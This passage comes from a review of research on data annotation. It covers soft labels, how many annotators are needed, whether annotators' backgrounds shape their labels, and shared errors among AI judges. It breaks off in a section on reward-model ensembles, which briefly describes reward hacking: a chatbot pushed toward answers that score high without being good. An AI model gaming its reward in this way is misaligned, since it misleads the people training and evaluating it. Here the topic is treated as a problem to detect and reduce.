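| Refer | 94 | 667 |
| Don't refer | 372 | 144 |

The specialist reversed the referral decision on 1,039 photographs, or 81%, agreeing with the model each time. Counting smaller changes on the four-step risk scale, the specialist changed 85% of the labels. Most of the flagged labels were therefore probably wrong, but the researchers did not have the specialist regrade a random sample, so we don't know how many ordinary labels the specialist would have changed. The specialist also wasn't always reliable. On one photograph, the specialist agreed with the original grader that there was no glaucoma, but a second specialist agreed with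 the model.

Removing low-scoring labels also helped when the training set was small. From a random 40,000 photographs, Hsu and colleagues kept the 30,000 with the best scores, while preserving the share of positive labels. On three separate test sets, a model trained on these 30,000 did significantly better than one trained on all 40,000. Its AUCs were 0.927, 0.843 and 0.882, slightly below the 0.933, 0.855 and 0.886 of a model trained on the full set of 70,000. Removing low-scoring labels from the full set brought no improvement.

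This method holds out photographs rather than annotators, and because the researchers split the photographs at random, both models learned from largely the same graders. If most graders misread a certain kind of eye, both models would learn the mistake, and the method would flag the few graders who read it correctly. Glaucoma specialists had labelled most of the photographs, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may favour the specialists' point of view. On an ambiguous photograph, a low score may mean only that the grader held a minority opinion, and deleting the label would remove that opinion from the training data.

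## Experiments on training with the spread of labels and on how many annotators it takes

Deleting minority labels from a training set makes sense only if most of them are mistakes. Many researchers instead train on the full spread of labels, because they expect the model to learn something from the disagreement that it couldn't learn from a single label per item.

### Fifty-one judgements on each photograph

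The claim that this makes models more robust comes largely from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used 10,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the collection also used in the corruption experiments. The photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels, so some are hard to make out. The researchers paid 2,571 online workers to sort 200 photographs each into the ten categories, which gave about 51 judgements per photograph.

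They then trained two versions of each of eight types of image-recognition network, one on each photograph's official label and the other on a soft label showing how the workers' answers were split. The test photographs ranged from others in the same collection to a set of unfamiliar subjects, such as an ibex labelled "deer" and a zebra labelled "horse". The penalty in the table is the usual training penalty, calculated against the official label.

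| Test photographs | Accuracy, official labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Penalty, official labels | Penalty, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Most different | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels raised accuracy slightly for every network on every test set. The penalty fell by much more than accuracy rose because it also depends on confidence. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. On the most different photographs, they still made almost as many mistakes but were less confident in them.

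This experiment used the official label, which is usually correct, as its baseline. The researchers did not train a network on one worker's choices or on the workers' majority vote, so the experiment did not compare several annotators with one. The result shows that the spread of opinion can add useful information even to a good label.

Peterson and colleagues also checked whether any soft label would do. They first trained the networks on 50,000 other photographs with official labels, then gave them a second round of training with different targets. These are the penalties for one network, VGG:

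| Labels in the second round | Penalty against workers' labels | Penalty against official labels, new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Blends of two photographs and their labels | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| One average spread for each category | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Each photograph's own spread | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Training on each photograph's own spread of labels worked best for predicting how the workers would divide. On new photographs, however, using one average spread per category, such as cats or dogs, did almost as well. With another network, PyramidNet, the averages did slightly better than the separate spreads. A developer needs far fewer labels to estimate ten averages than 10,000 separate spreads. In this second round, the researchers found no loss of accuracy from using the workers' labels and reported no gain.

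The same paper tested the networks against adversarial attacks, which alter an image's pixels slightly to make a network misclassify it. After a one-step attack, accuracy averaged 21% for the networks trained on official labels and 25% for those trained on soft labels. Soft labels helped five of the eight networks, hurt two and made no difference to one. They also halved the average penalty, from 5.7 to 2.8. But a network can halve its penalty this way and still give the wrong answer, because that only raises the probability it gives the correct category from 0.3% to 6%. Soft labels gave little protection against an attack repeated in many small steps, which reduced accuracy to 1%, compared with 0% for official labels.

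### Six people's probabilities instead of 51 choices

Few projects can afford 51 annotators per item, especially if the annotators are specialists. One way to use fewer is to ask each annotator how likely they think each label is, because a single choice hides their uncertainty. If 51 people are all 51% sure that a photograph shows a frog and 49% sure that it shows a cat, they will all choose "frog", and the soft label will give "frog" a probability of 100%.

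Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, therefore asked for probabilities. They showed 1,000 of the same photographs, mostly ones the earlier workers had disagreed on, to about six people each. Each person named the most likely category and its probability, could add a second, and ticked the categories they considered impossible. They trained networks on 7,000 photographs, changing the labels on only 900 of them, and scored the networks on how well they predicted the earlier workers' labels for 3,000 others.

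| Labels on the 900 photographs | Penalty | Annotators' time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 2.03 | – |
| All ten categories equally likely | 1.60 | none |
| 51 people's single choices | 1.33 | 92 seconds |
| Six people's probabilities | 1.37 | 192 seconds |

Training on probabilities from six people worked about as well as training on choices from 51, with a difference within the margin of error. But giving probabilities took each person 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a choice, so the total annotation time was about twice as long. Collins and colleagues suggest the method for fields such as medicine, where annotators are hard to recruit, although they tested it only on online workers.

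A simpler version may be a better use of annotators' time. When the researchers kept only each person's top two categories and treated them as equally likely, the penalty was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full answers under the same training procedure. They estimate that collecting the simpler answers would take six people 77 seconds per photograph, assuming that every part of the original questionnaire took equally long.

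The second row of the table complicates the case for soft labels. Labels that gave all ten categories equal probability closed about 60% of the gap between the official labels and the 51 choices. Much of the benefit, at least on this measure, seems to come from lowering the network's confidence on hard photographs. But the researchers knew which photographs were hard only because the earlier workers had disagreed about them.

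### A hundred labels on each pair of sentences

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether artificial uncertainty can replace real disagreement between annotators, and how many annotators are needed to capture that disagreement. The data were 3,113 sentence pairs from MNLI and a similar collection, SNLI. Each pair had 100 labels, each of them "follows", "contradicts" or "neutral". In one pair, which Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) reproduce in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second is "A woman is listening to music." Of the 100 annotators, 93 chose "neutral" and 7 chose "follows".

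Kohli trained language models on 2,179 of the pairs and tested them on 467 others, mainly using two measures. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares of people who chose each answer. If h is the share of people who chose an answer and p is the model's probability for it, the divergence for one pair is the sum over the three answers of

h × ln(h / p)

Suppose annotators split 62%, 25% and 13% across three labels. A model that outputs 70%, 20% and 10% has a divergence of 0.01 from that split, while an overconfident one that outputs 90%, 5% and 5% has a divergence of 0.30.

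Entropy correlation measures how closely the model's uncertainty tracks disagreement among people. The entropy of a set of shares is the sum of −h × log₂ h, where h is each share. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1.58 if people divide equally among three answers. The headphones pair has an entropy of 0.37, and the 62–25–13 split has an entropy of 1.31. Kohli calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities in the same way and correlated it with the entropy of people's answers across all test pairs. A developer could use a model with a high correlation to decide which items to send to a person. But the measure ignores which answer is popular, so a model that gave 93% to "follows" on the headphones pair would match the entropy of people's answers despite being wrong.

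The simpler alternative is label smoothing, which takes the majority's answer and spreads a fixed part of the probability equally over all the answers. At a strength of 0.3, the target for every pair is 80% for the majority's answer and 10% for each of the other two, however the votes were split. The table shows the best result on each measure from five strengths.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence (lower is better) | Entropy correlation |
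|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, best of five strengths | 0.775 | 0.175 | 0.489 |
| Spread of 100 labels | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence without extra annotations, but almost none of the improvement in entropy correlation. Grouping the test pairs by how much people disagreed about them shows why. The figures are KL divergences.

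| Training labels | Least disputed third | Middle third | Most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, strength 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, strength 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Spread of 100 labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Strong smoothing did slightly better than the real labels on the most disputed pairs, but its error on the clearest pairs was more than twice as large as theirs. Smoothing lowers the model's confidence on every item, so it can't train the model to distinguish disputed items from clear ones. A project needs extra annotators to find disputed items, but may not need them if it only wants a less overconfident model.

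Soft labels raised the main model's accuracy from 0.769 to 0.778, which is about four more correct pairs out of 467 in the test set and is not statistically significant. The gains were larger for models that started with lower accuracy. RoBERTa-large improved from 0.747 to 0.784, and the main model improved from 0.684 to 0.739 when Kohli left out its earlier training on similar sentence pairs. Soft labels may therefore improve accuracy mainly when a model has more to learn from the new data.

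### How many labels per item

Kohli trained models on random samples of the 100 labels to find out how many annotators are needed. Training on all 100 labels gave better results than training on the majority's answer, and each percentage is the share of that improvement achieved with a sample.

| Labels per pair | KL divergence | Share of gain | Entropy correlation | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
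| Majority of all 100 | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Models trained on the spread of three labels did better on both measures than models trained on the majority answer from all 100, so the way a developer uses labels can matter more for these measures than the number of labels.

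Entropy correlation needs more labels because small samples often make disputed items look settled. If 90% of people agree about a pair, three annotators will be unanimous 73% of the time. If people are split 60–40, they will still be unanimous 28% of the time, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence of which kind of pair it is. With ten annotators, the chances of a unanimous vote are 35% and 0.6%. KL divergence depends mostly on the share of people who chose the most popular answer, which a few labels are enough to estimate fairly well.

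A simple correction helps when labels are scarce. Kohli added a third of a label to each answer's count before calculating the shares, so three unanimous votes became 83%, 8% and 8% instead of 100%, 0% and 0%. With ten labels per pair, this brought KL divergence to 0.137, close to the 0.136 from 100 labels in the same series of runs. Entropy correlation also rose, to 0.617, but remained below the 0.640 from 100 labels.

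The numbers of annotators in the table are rough guides. With ten labels per item, individual training runs achieved 87% to 95% of the gain in KL divergence and 65% to 80% of the gain in entropy correlation. Kohli also used all 100 labels on the validation pairs to choose which version of each model to keep, so a project with only ten labels per item throughout would probably do somewhat worse. The training set was small, the task had only three answers, and the models were much smaller than current chatbots.

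### New labels and a second task

A soft-label model might only be learning the habits of the annotators who labelled its data. To check, Kohli built the training labels from 80 of the 100 annotations on each pair and scored every model against the other 20. The soft-label model still had the highest entropy correlation, at 0.577, compared with 0.425 for the majority-vote model and 0.417 for the best smoothed model.

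This is a weaker check than testing on held-out annotators. The dataset records how many people chose each answer but not who they were, so Kohli could not keep all of any one person's labels out of training. Someone who gave one of the 20 labels on a test pair may also have given one of the 80 on some training pairs.

Kohli repeated the experiment on 990 chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Labels from three raters gave 90% of the gain in KL divergence and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation. Ten raters gave 96% and 83%, and twenty gave 97% and 90%, so the same gap between the measures appeared in this task too. Kohli calls this test exploratory because the data differed from the sentence pairs in six ways, including the number of possible answers and the balance between them. Kohli also did not test label smoothing on the conversations, so it might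 work better there.

Kohli tested Dawid and Skene's algorithm on the safety ratings, which are a matter of judgement. With ten raters per conversation, the raw shares had an entropy correlation of 0.71 with the full panel's ratings, compared with 0.30 for the algorithm's probabilities. The algorithm gave one label a probability above 99% on 92% of the conversations. It assumes that each conversation is either safe or unsafe, so it treated many of the people who answered "safe" as unreliable. This is a fault only if the aim is to preserve the disagreement. If each conversation does have one correct rating, the algorithm's labels could be nearer to it than the raw shares, and Kohli's test would not show this.

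### More items or more labels per item

Kohli kept the set of items fixed and varied only the number of labels on each. Most projects have a fixed budget, so labelling an item ten times means leaving nine others unlabelled. Researchers have studied this trade-off since at least 2008, when Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis asked when it is worth getting another label for the same item. Kohli points out that their work aimed to make the majority vote more accurate, not to represent disagreement more faithfully.

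In a hypothetical case, a developer can pay for 3,000 labels on a question with two equally common answers. Each annotator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The developer could use the labels either to train a model or to compare two finished models, A and B. Model A is right on 90% of items and B on 85%. A is right and B is wrong on 10% of items, and B is right and A is wrong on 5%.

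With one label per item, the label matches the correct model 80% of the time and the other model 20%, so A's real lead of 5 points shrinks to 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points. A majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, so the measured lead is 4 points, but the same number of labels covers only a third as many items, and chance affects the result more. The table also gives the training value of each set of labels, converted into correct labels as in the digit experiment.

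| Use of 3,000 labels | Labels right | Worth in correct labels, for training | A's measured lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 items, one label each | 80% | about 830 | 3.0 points | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 items, majority of three | 89.6% | about 520 | 4.0 points | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 600 items, majority of five | 94.2% | about 410 | 4.4 points | 1.6 | 2.8 |

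One label per item is the best choice for both purposes, because a label on a new item always adds new information, while several labels on the same item partly repeat one another. However, the single-label test understates model A's lead, so it is better for choosing between models than for reporting their accuracy.

When new items are expensive, however, as when each one is a tissue slide with a biopsy result, extra labels on the same items can be a better use of money. If an item costs as much as ten labels, a developer with the budget for 11,000 labels can buy either 1,000 items with one label each or 733 items with five labels each. A's lead would be 2.5 standard errors with the first set and 3.1 with the second.

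The example also assumes that every item has a correct answer and that errors are random, so the developer should still divide the items among several people. A developer who wants to know which items people disagree about needs several labels on at least some items.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of sentence pairs with one label and pairs with ten. They replaced 5,000 of the single-label pairs with 500 ten-label pairs, which kept the total number of labels the same. The model trained on the single-label pairs first and the ten-label pairs last. The test pairs came from the two collections that Kohli used.

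| Test | Single labels only | With 500 ten-label pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, KL divergence | 0.548 | 0.211 |
| MNLI, KL divergence | 0.799 | 0.180 |
| MNLI, accuracy against the majority of 100 newer labels | 60.4% | 69.1% |
| MNLI, accuracy against the majority of the original five labels | 67.0% | 64.6% |

The improvement looks very large for a change to so few items, but the number of labels per item may not be the only cause. The ten-label pairs and the labels behind most of the test scores came from the newer round of labelling, with 100 people per pair, while the single labels came from the original annotators. The model may have improved partly because the last data it trained on came from the same group of annotators as most of the test labels. The last row fits this explanation, since accuracy fell when the test labels came from the original annotators.

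The two crowds differed on some pairs. The original five annotators voted 3–2 that the second sentence followed in the headphones example, but only 7 of the 100 later annotators thought so. If 7% were the true share, five people would produce such a majority only about three times in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues may have picked an extreme example, but a fair test of their idea would also need 5,000 single labels from the newer crowd.

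Their other task was to name the types that fit a phrase, such as "festival" and "ceremony" for a celebration. There too, they found it better to give some items two labels than to label as many items as possible. But those items had several correct types, so a second label added another correct answer, which is a different benefit from a second opinion on a disputed item.

### Which training method works best

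Uma and colleagues used six datasets to compare the main ways of training on several labels per item, repeating each experiment at least ten times. The table shows three of the datasets. The gold labels are the datasets' official answers, and the penalty measures how badly a model predicts the spread of the annotators' labels.

| Dataset and measure | Trained on gold labels | Trained on majority vote | Trained on soft labels |
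|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 89.1% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Photographs of places, accuracy | 97.2% | 80.2% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy | 65.6% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| Parts of speech, penalty | 3.35 | 2.58 | 1.36 |
| Photographs of places, penalty | 5.16 | 3.07 | 1.64 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, penalty | 2.61 | 2.63 | 1.11 |

The best training method depends on which labels are used for testing. Models trained on gold labels were the most accurate on three of the five datasets that had gold labels for training, sometimes by around ten points. When models were scored against the spread of labels, training on the annotators' disagreements always helped. Part of the gold-trained models' lead comes from learning the same conventions that decide the test answers. Even so, a developer who wants to reproduce an official standard can't count on labels from a handful of online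 workers as a substitute. The exception was CIFAR-10, where each photograph was labeled by 51 mostly accurate workers.

Discarding disputed items from a training set is risky. Uma and colleagues also tried removing the items on which annotators agreed less than average. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, this lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 72.2% on parts of speech and from 60.7% to 54.8% on a set of sentence pairs. Accuracy rose only on the photographs of places, from 80.2% to 86.1%.

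*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 methods on six language datasets. Two of the simplest, repeated labelling and training on soft labels, did best. Repeated labelling treats each annotator's label as a separate training example, so an item with three labels appears three times. Methods that learn each annotator's labels separately ranked lower.

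Each of the two simple methods beat majority vote in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Most of the exceptions involved measures that accept only the majority's answer:

| What the measure rewards | Repeated labelling beat majority vote | Soft labels beat majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the majority's answer | 19 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Matching the spread of labels | 49 of 52 | 50 of 52 |

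With the larger type of model, LLaMA 3 8B, soft labels beat majority vote in only 6 of the 12 comparisons scored against the majority's answer. This agrees with Kohli's finding that accuracy hardly changed for a model that was already good at the task. Repeated labelling did better than soft labels with LLaMA on some datasets, but it multiplies the size of the training set by the number of labels per item, which was 100 for the sentence pairs.

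Kurniawan and colleagues also checked the measures against expert opinion. One of their datasets contained 11,000 descriptions of legal problems, which practising lawyers had sorted into 33 areas of law. They showed 18 lawyers pairs of outputs from models trained in different ways and asked which was more accurate. Measures of how closely a model matched the spread of labels generally ranked the training methods much as the lawyers did. Entropy correlation, which Kohli uses to argue for 20 or more annotators, was the only measure with no statistically significant relation to the lawyers' choices. However, the lawyers were judging accuracy, and Kohli recommends entropy correlation for finding items that people dispute. To test it for that purpose, researchers would need to check whether the items a model is unsure about are the ones on which lawyers want a second opinion.

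## Studies of who the annotators are and whether they share errors

A project can add annotators without adding diversity, which here means how differently the annotators judge and err. Twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.9 independent annotators under the formula for the effective number of annotators, while five people with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 3.6. Disagreement alone is not valuable, since people who label at random disagree with everyone and add no information. Many projects look for useful differences by recruiting from several demographic groups, which works only if people from different groups label differently.

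### What a rater's background explains

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In one of its two sets, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A "yes" to any question marked the conversation as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104.

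Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from these ratings in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote of three raters would label the conversation unsafe 78% of the time if they were drawn from the Black raters and 30% of the time if they were drawn from the White raters. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is not typical.

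Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 ratings by 252 people in the United States and India to measure the effect of raters' backgrounds across all the conversations. A statistical model with only a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation explained 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this only to 60%.

Background may still matter despite that small rise, because a rater's baseline already includes the effect of that person's background. The added factors alone explained 28% of the variation, but background accounts for less than that, because the round of data collection had the largest effect and the third round used different conversations.

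Neither race nor gender made a clear difference alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about half those of White men. A project that fills separate quotas for women and for Asian raters could therefore get quite different labels depending on which Asian women it hires. The model did not include the rater's country, and many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, so country may explain part of this difference. Some groups were also very small, and the finding that Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to harmful content is based on ten people.

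### Individuals reacting to particular items

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found even less evidence for broad group differences in four datasets of offensive or hateful comments. They considered the annotators' characteristics, the language of each comment, and interactions between the two. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted an effect only if it clearly remained afterwards.

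In the two datasets analysed in full, none of the retained effects came from an annotator characteristic alone. Most came from the wording, such as the number of hateful or negative words. Some characteristics mattered only in combination with the wording. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones.

Earlier researchers had found demographic differences in the same dataset. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their result differs because they gave each annotator a separate baseline. The dataset has 13,036 labels from 262 people, or about 50 each, so an analysis that treats every label as separate evidence counts one unusually strict woman as about 50 strict women.

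For a third dataset, the researchers split the annotators into two random halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both, so a project that recruits a second panel to match the first can expect only some of the same patterns. The researchers conclude that individual reactions to certain items may explain much of the variation in labels.

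The results from the fourth dataset are less informative than they look. The two annotator characteristics that remained in all three samples were whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers nearly restate the label, since someone who wants a comment removed will usually also call it toxic. The strict method can also miss small group differences, especially in samples of a large dataset.

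Maurer and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators to match the items. For example, comments with slurs against women should go to many women of different backgrounds, while uncontroversial comments may need fewer annotators. This could cost less than sending every item to a panel balanced on every characteristic, but the developer has to know in advance which items will divide people.

If individuals matter more than groups, a model could learn each annotator's habits. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a numerical profile of each annotator, of that person's other labels, or of both. The table shows how often the best of these three versions for each task correctly predicted an individual's label.

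| Task | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, with profiles | New annotators, text only | New annotators, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| Emotions | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Which text is funnier | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Speaker's commitment to a claim | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

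Annotator profiles improved the model's predictions by as much as 17 points for annotators it had trained on, but did not help with new annotators. A developer who wants a model to suit the public therefore needs a panel that resembles the public, and can't make up for an unrepresentative one by modeling its members' habits in more detail.

### Polarisation and the estimate of 20 annotators

Two groups can have the same average rating and still disagree strongly about particular comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, therefore looked at polarisation, which occurs when ratings of one item cluster at separate points on the scale. Their measure is the largest increase in count from one rating to the next, moving away from the most common rating, divided by the count of the most common rating. Suppose 20 people rate a comment from 1 to 5 and the counts are 8,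 2, 1, 3 and 6. The largest increase is 3, between ratings 4 and 5, so the polarisation is 3/8, or about 0.38. If the counts had a single peak, it would be 0.

If men disagree with women but members of each group agree, the ratings will be polarised overall and much less so within each group. The researchers compare polarisation within each group with polarisation in random groups of the same size.

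The researchers first checked whether any group could account for all the polarisation. In two datasets with about five ratings per comment, some comments stayed polarised in every possible group of three or more raters. They conclude that some polarisation can't be attributed to any group among the annotators present. The small number of ratings per comment may be enough to explain this. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, every group of three or more has a second peak. With eleven or more people on a five-point scale, at least three must give the same rating, and those three form an unpolarised group. This is why the DICES conversations, with 70 or more ratings each, had no unattributable polarisation.

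Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos report that gender and race were linked to polarisation in most of their datasets. One of these datasets is a set of social media comments in which Maurer and colleagues found no effect of race or gender that held across their samples. Both results can be true, because a group can be unusually divided or unusually united without giving higher ratings on average.

The evidence for the group effects has weaknesses, though. The largest effect, for transgender annotators, is based on 31 annotations. The significance test compares the observed value with the mean of many random splits, so running more splits can make even a tiny difference significant. The paper's formula gives a positive score to a group that is more divided than a random one, but its explanation gives that group a negative score. The results therefore support the claim that groups differ more strongly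 than they support any description of those differences.

To find out how many annotators such an analysis needs, the researchers drew repeated samples of different sizes and measured how much the polarisation estimates varied. Adding annotators beyond about 20 per item made the estimates only slightly steadier. This figure comes from DICES, the only dataset they knew of with enough ratings per item, and most of its conversations were not polarised.

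Twenty annotators are also too few if the developer recruits them without regard to group, because the measure needs at least three people from a group. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, a random panel of 20 will include three or more of its members only about a third of the time. A project that wants to study a minority's ratings has to recruit extra members of that minority, then give their ratings less weight in any estimate for the whole population.

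### The dispute over what diversity is for

Researchers also disagree about what to do with the differences they find. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) defends perspectivism, the view that a dataset should preserve divergent labels. In the weak version, a project collects many opinions and may then merge them into one label per item. In the strong version, it keeps all the labels for training and testing.

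They argue that a majority label may represent almost nobody. In one study they cite, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. They also argue that majority voting presents the opinion of the larger group as objective fact and silences people with a minority view. The opposing view, which they associate with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, is that differences between people's judgements are noise, which a project should average out by using several annotators.

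The right choice depends on whether the question has a correct answer. Suppose ten annotators split 7–3 on whether a chatbot's recommended drug dose exceeds the limit printed on the package, and 7–3 again on whether a joke it tells is offensive.

The first question has a correct answer. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the majority has a 99.6% chance of being right. Preserving the three dissenting labels would train the model to give an uncertain prediction for a dose that is almost certainly too high or almost certainly safe. The developer should recruit accurate people who make different mistakes, such as pharmacists trained in different places, whether or not they resemble the public.

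The split over the joke suggests that about 30% of the audience would be offended, which is what the developer needs to know. A majority label would discard that information. Here the annotators should resemble the audience, and their expertise matters much less. The company still has to decide whether to allow the joke, because no method of combining labels can settle that.

Many tasks mix questions that can have a correct answer with questions about each annotator's own view. In DICES, the label from the company's safety experts differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been judging whether a conversation broke the rules, which can have a correct answer. The raters may have been reporting what seemed harmful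 to them. A project could ask the two questions separately, then merge the labels for the first and keep the spread of labels for the second.

Cabitza and colleagues accept that some disagreement is plain error and say that separating it from real differences of opinion is an open problem. They also acknowledge that perspectivism costs more and makes models harder to test. They recommend at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question so that a majority can be statistically significant. With 12 raters, only a split of 10–2 or clearer would pass the usual significance test, so an 8–4 split would leave the majority's view uncertain.

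### AI models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models as annotators, and as judges that score other models' answers. Even when the models on a panel come from different companies, their errors overlap heavily. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

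Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the most accurate model from each company can therefore produce a panel whose members share many errors.

These shared errors also distort an AI judge's scores. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and a judge answers 80 correctly. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. The judge marks the model's answer correct when it matches the judge's own, so if they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15 questions, the model scores 64 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

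The problem remains in more recent tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The table compares each panel's majority vote with its best single model, for that study's 15 models and for the nine that Kohli tested.

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
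| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a developer could not tell from the vote which models were right. Without an answer key, the developer also wouldn't know which single model was best, so the last column shows what the panel lost through shared errors more than what the developer could easily have achieved.

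Unanimous votes from AI models are less reliable than they seem. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 MNLI pairs and were wrong on 9% of those. If they had erred independently, a unanimous vote would almost never have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

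Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from models in one family had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. One model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to only 48.2% with five.

People's errors seem to be more independent than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. On Kohli's sentence pairs and explanations, ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, which hides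 any mistake that most people share and may make the human panel look more independent than it is.

### Larger and better-chosen panels

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested whether a much larger panel would help, using the same three collections. When scored on whether each matched the human majority, 32 models were still equivalent to only about two independent votes.

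The researchers also found that the 32 models reproduced the spread of human opinion as accurately as between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the collection. Adding similar models without limit would raise those figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0. For ratings of toxic comments, a different panel of 32 models matched about 1.5 people. A developer could learn as much about how divided people are on an item by asking four people instead.

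Choosing the panel's members more carefully helped somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. In every case they found a swap that made the panel's errors more varied and raised the accuracy of its majority vote, though only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The improvement came from removing strong models that duplicated one another. But the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

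### Reward-model ensembles

Shared errors do more damage in reward models, which predict how much people will like a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot is trained to give answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines reward hacking as training pushing a chatbot towards answers that get a high predicted score without being correspondingly good. Such answers may be repetitive or far too long, for example.

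One remedy is an ensemble, which uses several reward models instead of one:

1. Train several reward models on people's preferences, changing something each time, such as the random starting values.
2. Have every reward model score each answer the chatbot produces.
3. Combine the scores, either by averaging them or more cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the scores disagree.
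4. Train the chatbot to produce answers with a high combined score.

The following made-up scores show which errors this can catch.

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | Average | Lowest | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
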